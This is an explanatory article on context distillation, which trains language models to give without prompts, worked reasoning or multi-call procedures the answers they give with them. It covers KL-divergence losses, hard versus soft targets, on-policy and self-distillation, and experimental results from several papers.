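# Context distillation: training slow deliberation into fast models

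## What does it mean to compile deliberation into a model's weights?

Context distillation collects the answers a language model gives with extra text in front of it, then trains the model to give those answers without that text. The text may be a page of instructions, a few solved examples, the model's own written reasoning, or several attempts that the model then combines. The extra text usually improves the answers, but it adds time and expense to every question.

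*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) introduced the term "context distillation" for training a model to behave as if a fixed set of sample conversations were in its prompt. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the idea to written reasoning. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu et al., 2024) extended it to procedures in which a model calls itself several times, and describes this as "compiling" the better answers back into the model. A compiler does the slow work of translating a program once, in advance, so that the program runs fast afterwards. Here the slow work is the model's deliberation, and training stores the result in the model's weights.

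### Weights, tokens and working memory

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page puts a token at roughly four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. To produce one token, the model runs all the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. This run, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text and starts the next pass. A 200-word answer therefore takes around 270 forward passes.

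A model's weights are the numbers it computes with, billions of them in a large model. Training sets them through many small adjustments, each bringing the model's predictions a little closer to a target. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. The weights do not change in ordinary use.

The context window is everything the model can refer to while it answers: the instructions, the question, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* page compares it to working memory and gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's current models. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a podcast interview from October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that a model keeps a "hazy recollection" of what it saw in training, while text in the context window is directly accessible. A model's answer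 to a question about a book will often be roughly right from training alone, but it will be much better if the relevant chapter is in the context window.

The model's own writing also enters its context window, which is why writing helps it think. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which have a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A later pass can look back at the intermediate results of an earlier pass, but it cannot bring a result from a high layer down to a low one. To do that, the model must write the result as a token, which the next pass reads in at the lowest layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of dependent steps must at some point go through the written text.

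Take 47 × 86. A model can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and that 47 × 6 is 282, and every later pass can then use both figures to reach 4,042. Text of this sort, written before the final answer, is a chain of thought. A direct answer is one that the model gives with no such text before it. (Even a direct answer takes many forward passes if it is long, so "direct" means that the model does no preparatory writing. It does not mean that the model computes the answer in a single step.)

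### Teacher and student

Ordinary distillation trains a small network, the student, to copy a larger system, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described this method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana. The best predictions often came from a very large network, or from averaging many networks, but such systems were too slow and expensive to offer to large numbers of users.

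The student copied the teacher's full probability distribution, which holds more information than the right answer alone. A teacher shown a picture of a BMW might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times higher than it gives "carrot". A student that has to match both numbers learns something about which things look alike. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match the large one.

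Context distillation also trains a student to copy a teacher, but the teacher's advantage comes from its context. In Hinton's setting, as Snell and colleagues explain, the teacher and student start with different weights. In theirs, the two start with identical weights and differ only in what they receive and what they have to predict. The teacher gets the question plus the help, and the student gets the question with little or no help. Thinking Machines' *Prompt Distillation*, a guide for users of the company's training tools, describes two steps. The teacher first answers a set of questions with the prompt in its context, and then training adjusts the student to predict those answers from the questions without the prompt. Many versions measure the remaining gap between teacher and student with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

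*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) allows the teacher to be a larger model, a frozen copy of the student, or the student itself, which changes as it learns. In each case, the teacher has information that the student won't have when it is used, which Song and Zheng (2026) call privileged information in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*.

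Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from context distillation. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in its context, a model gives a very high probability to 64 as the next item. A model fine-tuned on the list won't predict 64 straight away. It has learned that such lists are common, but it still needs the start of a count in its context before it will continue one. Context distillation aims to make the model continue from 64 as if the first 63 numbers were already there.

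### Four scaffolds

In context distillation, a scaffold is help that the teacher model has and the student model must work without. Four kinds are common.

The simplest scaffold is a prompt, a block of standing instructions. In the Thinking Machines guide, the teacher gets a prompt with instructions to identify the language of a text and reply with a two-letter code from a list. After training, the student receives only a line of Japanese and replies "ja". When the scaffold is a fixed prompt, people often call the method prompt distillation.

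The context can also consist of examples or documents. Snell and colleagues gave their teacher a handful of English questions, each paired with the database query that answers it, and trained the student to write such queries without the pairs. A shop could do much the same with its returns policy. The teacher would answer customers with the policy in its context, and the student would learn to answer them from its weights.

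Written reasoning can also be compiled into a model's weights. Snell and colleagues had a teacher model add eight-digit numbers step by step, removed the steps, and trained a student model to produce the sum immediately.

The last scaffold is a procedure that calls the model several times. In Rephrase and Respond, which Yu and colleagues studied, the first call rewrites the question more fully and the second answers the rewritten version. One of their test questions asks for the last letters of the words in "Edgar Bob", joined together. The student gets the original question and learns to answer without rewriting it first. In Branch-Solve-Merge, which Yu and colleagues used for grading answers, one call plans how to split a task into parts, further calls handle the parts, and a final call merges the results.

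The student has to learn different things depending on which scaffold is removed. If it loses the returns policy, it has to remember the policy, whereas if it loses its working, it has to do the same calculation in fewer serial steps, and its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can fit in. A method that is good at storing facts may not be good at saving steps, so success at distilling prompts is weak evidence that a method can distill reasoning.

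Yu and colleagues borrow two labels from psychology. System 1 is a model that responds directly, and System 2 is any method that generates text before the answer, whether a single chain of thought or a dozen model calls. System 2 distillation trains a model to give directly the answers it reached with a System 2 method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces the labels to the psychologists Stanovich and West, who used them for quick, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking in people, and warns against treating the two as sharply bounded parts of a mind. The distinction is easy to draw for a language model, since anyone can check whether it generates text before the answer.

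### What the scaffold costs

Early arguments for context distillation were about saving context space and computing resources. Askell and colleagues noted that a standing prompt took up part of a finite context window, 8,192 tokens in their models, and also used computing power and memory each time the model ran. Snell and colleagues pointed out that instructions and written reasoning can be more than ten times as long as the question. In one of their experiments, the teacher model processed 11.1 times as many tokens as the student.

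Part of that case has since weakened. Context windows are now over a hundred times larger, although Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall still fall as a window fills up. Providers have also made repeated prompts cheap by caching them, which means storing the processed prompt and reusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the price of the company's most capable generally available model: $8 per million tokens of input, $40 per million tokens of output, and $0.20 per million tokens of input that it reads from the cache. At those rates a 10,000-token prompt costs 8 cents per question when the model processes it afresh, and a fifth of a cent from the cache. (The first use costs somewhat more, because storing the prompt carries a surcharge.)

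Caching helps much less with reasoning, because the model writes its reasoning anew for each question. Anthropic bills that reasoning as output, so 2,000 tokens of it cost 8 cents every time. The user also has to wait for it, and Anthropic charges double for a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times faster. On cost alone, the argument for compiling written reasoning or a procedure of several calls is now much stronger than the argument for compiling a fixed prompt. Both require paying for a training run first, which only makes sense if enough questions follow.

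### Two meanings of "chain-of-thought distillation"

Researchers use the phrase "chain-of-thought distillation" for two procedures with nearly opposite results. In one, a smaller student model trains on the full text of a large model's step-by-step solutions and learns to write out its reasoning. Asked for 47 × 86, this student writes the two partial products and then 4,042. Its answers may get better, but it still has to generate every token of its reasoning, which a person can still read.

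The other procedure trains the student to produce only the teacher's final answers, without the steps, so it learns to reply 4,042 and nothing else. This saves the computation needed to write out the steps, but it leaves no reasoning to read. If the student still works through intermediate steps, it does so in its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Researchers call this an implicit chain of thought.

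According to Yu and colleagues, most earlier work on distilling chains of thought trained students to imitate the written steps. Their own goal was a student that writes no steps. They also describe an intermediate case, a project that trained a model to replace a search through many branching lines of thought with a single, shorter written chain. A result counts as compiling deliberation into the weights only if the student writes less before it answers.

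### Amplification, and the habit in the fingers

Researchers in AI safety proposed a similar scheme before anyone used the term context distillation. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification as a way to train models on tasks too large for a person to perform or judge. A human expert breaks a question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. Training then teaches the model to produce that answer without the expert or the copies. The improved model supplies the copies for the next round, so the expert's team gets stronger and the model has better answers to imitate. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a program standing in for the human. The training half of each round closely resembles the removal of a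 multi-call scaffold. The other half, in which a human decides how to split up the question and what counts as a good answer, has no counterpart in a recipe that only trains in a prompt.

People often explain compiling deliberation into weights by comparing it to human practice. Snell and colleagues use the example of typing a friend's phone number. The first few times, you recall the digits and look for each key, but after enough repetitions you can type the number without thinking about it. Yu and colleagues mention the drive to work, which takes planning on the first day and hardly any attention after a few months. Psychologists call this automaticity. Karpathy uses the example of sleep, which he suspects moves the day's events out of something like a context window and into the weights of the brain. He said in 2025 that language models had no equivalent. A few months later, Ye and colleagues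 tried something similar on a small scale. They had a model solve problems and write down general lessons from its own solutions, then trained those lessons into its weights.

These are analogies, and Karpathy calls his own imperfect. A person forms a habit by doing the slow version over and over, but the student model receives only finished answers, and training adjusts its weights until its own answers resemble them. The student doesn't necessarily learn to follow the teacher's steps faster. Christiano and colleagues say that the model trained under their scheme may solve the task in a totally different way from the decomposition that produced its training data. The word "compile" is also a little misleading, because a correct compiler preserves what a program does on every input, while distillation trains the student to match the teacher on the questions in the training set and relies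 on generalisation for the rest. Distillation can also fail on the task it is meant to teach. Yu and colleagues could not compile the chain of thought that their model needed for complex mathematics, and they note that people, too, have tasks they never learn to do without stopping to think.

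## How is a prompt trained into the weights?

To train a prompt into a model's weights, the developer chooses a set of inputs, collects the teacher's answers to them, and trains the student to give the same answers without the prompt.

Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 406* works through a small version of the language-labelling task, using an open model called Qwen3.5-4B. The prompt is about 245 words of rules, and the inputs are twelve sentences in twelve languages. With the rules in its context, the teacher labels ten sentences correctly, but it calls the Turkish one English and the Urdu one Arabic. The student then trains for ten steps on the bare sentences, each paired with the teacher's label. On twelve new sentences, without the rules, it also gets ten right, and it makes the same two mistakes. Nobody had corrected the teacher's labels, so the student learned the errors too. (The tutorial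 gives no score for the untrained model without the prompt. That model could perhaps tell Greek from Chinese already, so it is hard to know how much the student gained.)

### The loss

The loss is the number that training makes smaller, and here it measures how far the student is from the teacher. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wrote it as:

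L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the prompt and X is a piece of text. p₀(X | C) is the original model's distribution over text with the prompt in its context, and p_θ(X) is the student's distribution without it. Training changes only θ, the student's weights. D_KL is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

In practice the calculation goes token by token. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, average over the N tokens of an answer:

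L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ p_T(v) · ln( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

Here i runs over the positions in the answer and v over every token in the vocabulary. At each position, both models receive the question and the answer so far, and the teacher also receives the prompt. p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student then give to v as the next token. The teacher's probabilities weight the sum, which makes this the forward KL. (The answer can also come from the student, as Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, and Ye and colleagues combine student-written answers with the reverse KL, which uses the student's probabilities as weights.)

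Suppose the prompt is a shop's policy, which allows returns for thirty days, and the answer so far is "You can return the shoes within". To keep the sum short, suppose only three words can come next.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the loss | Training makes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thirty | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.30) = +0.785 | more likely |
| fourteen | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.50) = −0.181 | less likely |
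| sixty | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) = −0.069 | less likely |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | about 0.53 | |

The loss at this position is about 0.53 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The total is never negative, though individual terms can be. A model computes a raw score for each word before converting the scores to probabilities, and training pushes each score by an amount proportional to the teacher's probability minus the student's. That gives +0.50 for "thirty", −0.35 for "fourteen" and −0.15 for "sixty". The pushes shrink to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's, so a student that matched the teacher perfectly would still give "fourteen" a 15% chance.

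### Hard and soft targets

A soft target is the teacher's full set of probabilities. A hard target is only the text the teacher wrote, and the student trains to make each token of that text as likely as possible. Tutorial 406 uses hard targets.

If the teacher in the example picks its words at random according to its probabilities, it will write "thirty" in eight answers out of ten. Each of those answers pushes the student's scores by +0.70 for "thirty", −0.50 for "fourteen" and −0.20 for "sixty". An answer with "fourteen" pushes them by −0.30, +0.50 and −0.20, which makes the right word less likely. Over many answers, the pushes average out to the soft-target figures of +0.50, −0.35 and −0.15. Hard targets therefore give the same average push as soft targets, but with much more noise. This holds only if the teacher samples from its own probabilities. Developers often have it pick the most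 probable word every time, as Tutorial 406 does, and the student then learns to give "thirty" a probability close to 1.

Kujanpää and colleagues argue that the noise harms the student. If the student already agrees with the teacher, a soft target doesn't change it, but a hard target still pushes it to put all the probability on one word. The student needs many examples to average out these disturbances, which can meanwhile overwrite what it already knew (catastrophic forgetting).

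Soft targets also make the training text less important. The text only supplies the positions at which to compare the two models, so Kujanpää and colleagues add randomness when they generate answers. An occasional wrong word does little harm, because the teacher's probabilities for the next word are usually still sensible, and the student learns how to recover from the mistake.

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, compared the two kinds of target on the same data. They had a model generate conversations about a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with very few written resources, and then tested how well it could translate. Training on the text of the conversations scored 24.9 on chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a correct one. Training on the teacher's probabilities for the same conversations scored 33.5. The gain on questions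 about medical records was smaller, at 3.7 percentage points. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small block of stored activations that stands in for the document, so the gain may differ in size for ordinary context distillation.

Soft targets are not always available. Many leading models run behind a paid service that doesn't reveal their full probabilities, so other developers can only train on the text. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that blending hard and soft targets works better than using either alone, at least in ordinary distillation between language models.

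Storage is another difficulty. Askell and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so saving every probability at every position would have taken a lot of space. They saved the probabilities of only the 50 most likely tokens at each position and added the rest together into one extra category, so the KL divergence was computed over 51 categories. Recent work still uses versions of this shortcut.

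### The first prompt: helpful, honest and harmless

Askell and colleagues trained a 4,600-word prompt into a model's weights. It contained fourteen made-up conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written it without much planning, and none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request.

The researchers used existing text instead of having the teacher write answers. Half of it was general pretraining data and half came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They put the prompt in front of this text, recorded the teacher's probabilities for each next token, and trained students to produce the same probabilities from the text alone. The teacher was always their largest model, with 52 billion weights, so the results for smaller students combine the effect of the prompt with ordinary distillation from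 a bigger network. Only the 52-billion-weight student learned from a teacher with the same starting weights.

The distilled models did about as well as models with the prompt in context on many of the tests, but not all. Distillation and prompting reduced toxic text by similar amounts, and in the larger models the reduction was bigger when the opening text was toxic. Distilled models also did better than models fine-tuned on the text of the prompt, although most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers added two short sample conversations to the context of both.

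Contractors who compared pairs of responses slightly preferred the prompted model to its distilled version, choosing it about 54% of the time at both 13 billion and 52 billion weights. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence that distillation lost something. The contractors also compared the full prompt with a prompt of one sample conversation, and at 52 billion weights they preferred the full prompt 53% of the time. By this measure, the largest distilled model was roughly as good as the original model prompted with one sample conversation.

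### Inventing inputs for a new prompt

A developer with a new prompt may have no suitable inputs for it. In *Prompt Injection*, Choi, Jo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to generate them. This generator learned from existing pairs of prompts and inputs, such as database descriptions and questions about them, and then wrote plausible inputs for new prompts. The teacher received each generated input along with the prompt, while the student received only the input.

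The method recovered part of the prompt's benefit. In one test, a small model with 220 million weights had to turn English questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. It got 57.9% right with the database description in its context, 14.5% without it, and 36.6% after distillation. Training the model on the text of the description instead raised the score only to 16.9%. On a test of identifying what pronouns refer to, the score was 63.3% after distillation and 63.6% with the prompt.

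It did much worse on two tasks with longer and more complicated inputs. On one of these, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it raised the score only from 64.2% to 64.5%, compared with 67.9% for the prompt. Training directly on the prompt text reached 67.7%. Choi and colleagues blame the weak results on the generator, which invented poor inputs for these tasks.

(The name "prompt injection" now means something else, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defence that turns context distillation around. The teacher processes clean text, the student processes the same text with an attack inserted, and training teaches the student to respond as if the attack weren't there.)

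### Four choices

Snell and colleagues describe a general method in which the developer makes four choices. The input distribution is the set of raw inputs to train on. The teacher template determines what text surrounds each input when the teacher sees it, such as instructions or solved examples, and the student template does the same for the student. The answer extractor selects the part of the teacher's output that the student must predict. It can keep everything or drop the written reasoning and keep only the final answer, as in their experiment on eight-digit addition. They treat the Anthropic method and Choi's as special cases, with a fixed prompt, a student that receives the bare input, and an extractor that keeps everything.

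The student template can still contain some instructions. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) describes a deployed system that labels 34 grammar concepts in text. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 needed a 3,810-token prompt with definitions, edge cases and examples. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on examples of the task, uses a 375-token prompt with the concept names, the output format and a few brief rules.

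Snell and colleagues first tested whether a student could absorb written instructions. Their model, TK-Instruct, had 11 billion weights and was already good at following instructions. They scored its answers with Rouge-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording and word order match a reference answer. Without the instructions, the student scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after. The teacher scored 43.4, so distillation closed about three-quarters of the gap, and the student processed far fewer tokens. When they added explanations to the prompts for ten tasks, the student tended to gain most on the tasks where the explanations had helped the teacher most.

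They also used context distillation as an alternative to ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples. The task was again to turn English questions into SQL, this time with a 6.7-billion-weight model trained on code.

| Method | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the examples | 13.4 | 18.9 |
| Context distillation | 22.1 | 27.9 |
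| Teacher, with the examples in its context | 27.7 | 28.2 |

The figures are percentages of queries that exactly matched the correct one. The baseline had one advantage, since the researchers reported the best score among its 25 passes over the data. But it trained on only the four or eight examples, whereas the distilled student trained on thousands of questions and answers that the teacher had generated from them. Part of the gain probably comes from this extra data. That is still a benefit, because the extra questions required no more human work.

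The method can also train a model on more examples than fit in its context window. For databases with very long descriptions, only four examples would fit, so Snell and colleagues gave the teacher different random sets of four drawn from eight. The student, which already had four examples in its own context, improved modestly, from 14.2% to 16.2% accuracy.

Another experiment tested how cleanly context distillation can edit a model's knowledge by training false facts into it. The student's score on reworded questions about the new facts rose from 34 to 79, slightly above the teacher's 73. But its score on related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 80 to 48. The teacher scored only 58 on these, so the prompt was already affecting answers about related facts, and distillation made the problem worse.

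### The inputs decide what the student learns

The loss compares the teacher and student only on the inputs the developer chose, so any rule that gives the right answers on those inputs will satisfy it. Snell and colleagues showed how this can go wrong when they trained a model to associate numbers with tasks. The student received an input and a number that was supposed to tell it which of four tasks to do, such as answering a question about a tweet or completing a story.

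In the "naive" version, each number appeared only with inputs from its own task, so the student could work out the task from the input alone, for example by recognizing a tweet. In the "mixed" version, any number could appear with any input, so the student had to use the number to identify the task.

The researchers then reassigned the numbers to different tasks, retrained the model, and tested it with both right and wrong numbers. With the right numbers, the student trained on naive inputs scored 68 and the one trained on mixed inputs scored 70. A model that relied on the number should do badly on the original task when given the wrong one. The mixed student's score fell to 16, but the naive student still scored 61. Before training, the model scored 49 with the right number and 48 with the wrong one, which shows how much it could guess from the input alone. A developer who tested only with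 the right numbers would have concluded that both students had learned the association.

Inputs are also useless for training if the teacher would answer them the same way without the prompt. The two models then already agree, so the loss is close to zero and the student learns nothing about the prompt. Kujanpää and colleagues therefore generate questions about the document they want to train into the student. A few unrelated questions do no harm, but they waste computing time.

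*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) measured how much the number and quality of inputs matter. The student model had to work out the price of a shopping cart under 30 discount rules, such as 10% off for teachers who spend at least $50. Trained on only three example questions, it got 3% of prices right. Adding 8,000 questions written by a model raised accuracy to 30%. Accuracy reached 36% when the teacher received only the rules that applied to each question, because the teacher made fewer mistakes with fewer rules to consider. This was higher than the same model scored with all 30 rules in its context.

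The variety of the training conversations matters as well as their quantity. When Eyuboglu and colleagues used one general request to generate all their conversations about the Kalamang grammar book, the model scored 24.1 on translation. With five types of request, including summaries and creative tasks, it scored 32.0. Training on the raw text of a source is a more extreme case of low variety. A model trained this way on a set of financial documents could reproduce the text almost perfectly but did poorly on other kinds of questions about it.

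Training on inputs unrelated to the prompt can help preserve the model's other behaviour. Kujanpää and colleagues add general instructions to the training data and penalise the student whenever its predictions on them move away from the original model's. The student is therefore trained to change its answers about the document while leaving its other answers as they were.

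## Should the student learn from the teacher's answers or from its own?

In most of the methods described so far, the student trains on text from the teacher or from an existing collection. In use, it continues its own text, so an early slip affects everything after it. Suppose a student working out 47 × 86 writes that 47 × 80 is 3,670 instead of 3,760. If the teacher never made that slip, the student has had no practice in correcting it, and will probably add 282 and answer 3,952.

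Song and Zheng connect this problem to older research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. If the student has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers, a 1,000-token answer will contain about 50 bad tokens on average. An answer twice as long will contain almost four times as many, because it has more chances to go wrong and more text to spoil afterwards. A student that recovered after each bad token would average 0.1 bad tokens in the shorter answer and 0.2 in the longer one.

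A 2011 method called DAgger dealt with this by letting the learner act and then asking the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached. This helps only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and the learner can pick up the corrections.

### Scoring the student's own text

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model's current way of choosing what to do next, and text is on-policy if the current student wrote it. When the teacher has a scaffold, training goes like this:

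1. The student answers a question without the scaffold.
2. The teacher receives the scaffold, the question and the student's answer. It writes nothing. At every position it computes a probability for each possible next token, given the student's text up to that point.
3. The training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities, averaged over the answer.
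4. The adjusted student answers more questions, and the teacher scores the new answers.

Ye and colleagues, at Microsoft, published this procedure in February 2026 as On-Policy Context Distillation. In the notation used above for the forward KL, their loss is:

L(θ) = E[ (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ p_S(v) · ln( p_S(v) / p_T(v) ) ]

E averages over the training questions and the current student's answers to them. This is the reverse KL, and the N positions are now positions in the student's answer. To save computation, Ye and colleagues sum over only the student's 256 most likely tokens at each position.

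In the multiplication example, the teacher reads "3,670" in the student's text. If the teacher then gives a high probability to a word like "wait", training makes the student more likely to stop and check.

Most of the extra computation goes into generating the student's answers. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, point out that the student has to write its answer one token at a time, while the teacher can score all the positions at once. Developers of leading models use on-policy distillation anyway. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, name DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3 among the models trained partly this way. One common use is to train several specialist models by reinforcement learning and then distil them all into a single student.

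### Forward and reverse KL

The two directions of KL divergence penalise different mistakes. Suppose an answer so far reads "The shop will", the next words must be about the customer's money, and only three verbs can come next. Neither student below matches the teacher.

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| return | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
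| retain | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Forward KL from the teacher | | 0.32 | 1.24 |
| Reverse KL from the teacher | | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for student A because it averages over the words the teacher would write. The teacher writes "return" about half the time, but student B gives that word only 2%, which adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.02) = 1.57 to student B's loss. The negative term for "refund" brings the total down to 1.24. Reverse KL is lower for student B because it averages over the words the student would write. Student A writes "retain" a third of the time and the teacher only 2%, which adds 1/3 × ln((1/3)/0.02), or about 0.94, to student A's loss.

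For fluent text, student A is much worse. It tells one customer in three that the shop will keep their money. Over twenty choices like this one, it has a 0.03% chance of avoiding the bad word every time, compared with 67% for student B and for the teacher. Student B almost always says "refund", which does no harm in a letter to a customer. But this lack of variety can matter in hard mathematics, where a model may get several attempts and gains nothing by repeating the same approach. Robert and Qader describe an earlier comparison on translation, summarising and arithmetic, in which reverse KL gave the best scores and the least variety, while forward KL gave the worst scores and the most variety.

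The direction matters most when the student can't match the teacher exactly, and a student without the scaffold often can't.

### Training in lessons and system prompts

In the main experiment by Ye and colleagues, mentioned earlier, a model learned from lessons it had drawn from its own work. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, solved maths problems with no check on whether its solutions were right. One lesson it drew was that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The lessons from ten problems became the teacher's scaffold, and the student trained on-policy for 50 steps of 128 problems each.

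Other experiments used two text-based games and two system prompts (standing instructions), one for answering multiple-choice medical questions and one for recognising hateful posts. In every case below, the teacher was a frozen copy of the student with the scaffold in its context. In the older form of context distillation, the teacher wrote the answers and the training loss was forward KL.

| Task and model | No scaffold | Scaffold in context | Older context distillation | On-policy |
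|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Frozen Lake game, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Medical prompt, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Medical prompt, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Safety prompt, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety prompt, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

The on-policy student usually did best, but its lead over the older method was often small. On maths the lead was 1.2 points, and each score varied by about half a point depending on which lessons the teacher received. On Frozen Lake the variation was larger than the lead. Both kinds of student also beat the model that still had the scaffold. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the students' training on extra problems that the original model never saw. They also saved the model every two steps and reported the version with the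 highest test score, which favours a trained model over an untrained one. The comparison with the older method changes both who writes the training text and the direction of the KL, so we can't tell which of the two mattered.

They also tested whether training made the student worse at other tasks. After on-policy training on the safety prompt, a 3-billion-weight student kept its original score on medical questions, while the older method lowered it by about 4 points. On a test of following instructions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 67.3 before learning Frozen Lake, 67.1 after on-policy training and 65.1 after the older method. For the maths model, the difference was only half a point.

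The student learned much better from a stable teacher. Accuracy on the puzzle game Sokoban was 53.9% with a frozen teacher and 18.8% when the teacher was the student itself, which changed at every step.

### The model as its own teacher

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with privileged information in its context. That information can be a fixed prompt, such as a returns policy, which the student can memorise and use for every customer. Most of the work in 2026 instead gives the teacher something different for each question, such as the answer. Since the solution to one maths problem is little use on the next, the student gains only if the teacher's scores contain more general information about how to solve problems.

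Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, gave the teacher a worked solution and told it to solve the problem in its own way. The teacher scored the student's attempt, which stopped at 1,024 tokens, without writing out a solution itself. They compared this with fine-tuning on the worked solutions and with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, which used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens per problem. The figures are average accuracy on three competition problem sets, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

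| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on solutions | Reinforcement learning (best) | Self-distillation (100 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 |

The gain is clear only for the smallest model. Zhao and colleagues also report each model's best score during training, which puts self-distillation ahead at every size, but choosing the best of several scores inflates the result. These sets are small, too. Robert and Qader note that AIME has only thirty questions, so one question is worth more than three points in a single run. (Zhao and colleagues averaged twelve attempts at each, which helps.)

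Zhao and colleagues found that forward KL worked better than reverse KL, the opposite of what Ye and colleagues concluded. Qwen3-1.7B scored 36.7 on AIME 2025 before training. After 50 steps, it scored 43.9 with forward KL and 37.5 with reverse KL. They also had to cap how much any single word could add to the loss, because the teacher and student differed more on connecting words than on mathematical content, and those words would have dominated training.

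Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used an expert's example answer as the privileged information. They too found that forward KL worked best in practice, although their theory supported reverse KL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on facts about natural disasters that happened after its original training. With their method, the model answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%.

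They also ran the most direct test of whether the student should learn from the teacher's text or its own. On a task about choosing the right software tool, they had the same well-informed teacher write the training text, then trained the student on it once with hard targets and once with soft ones. Both versions beat ordinary fine-tuning but did worse than training on the student's own text.

The method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It did worse than fine-tuning on a 3-billion-weight model, which was too weak to make good use of the examples. It did better by 4 points at 7 billion weights and by 7 points at 14 billion. Some students also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." and used them when they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss got rid of these phrases.

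Song and Zheng sort the variants mainly by what the teacher sees, which may be a solution, a demonstration, lessons from past work, feedback or extra visual information. In SDPO, a method that uses feedback, the student writes a program, the computer runs it, and the teacher scores the program again with the error message in its context. Robert and Qader report that SDPO solved 48.8% of problems on a coding benchmark, compared with 41.2% for reinforcement learning.

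### Drift and forgetting

To test for catastrophic forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on each task dropped once training on the next one began. They suggest this is because the teacher stays close to the original model. The teacher's KL divergence from the original was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same examples.

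Shenfeld's method still trains the student to match the teacher's full distribution, which is why *iSDFT* (2026) calls it the "maximum-plasticity" choice. A gentler method might only move the student toward that distribution.

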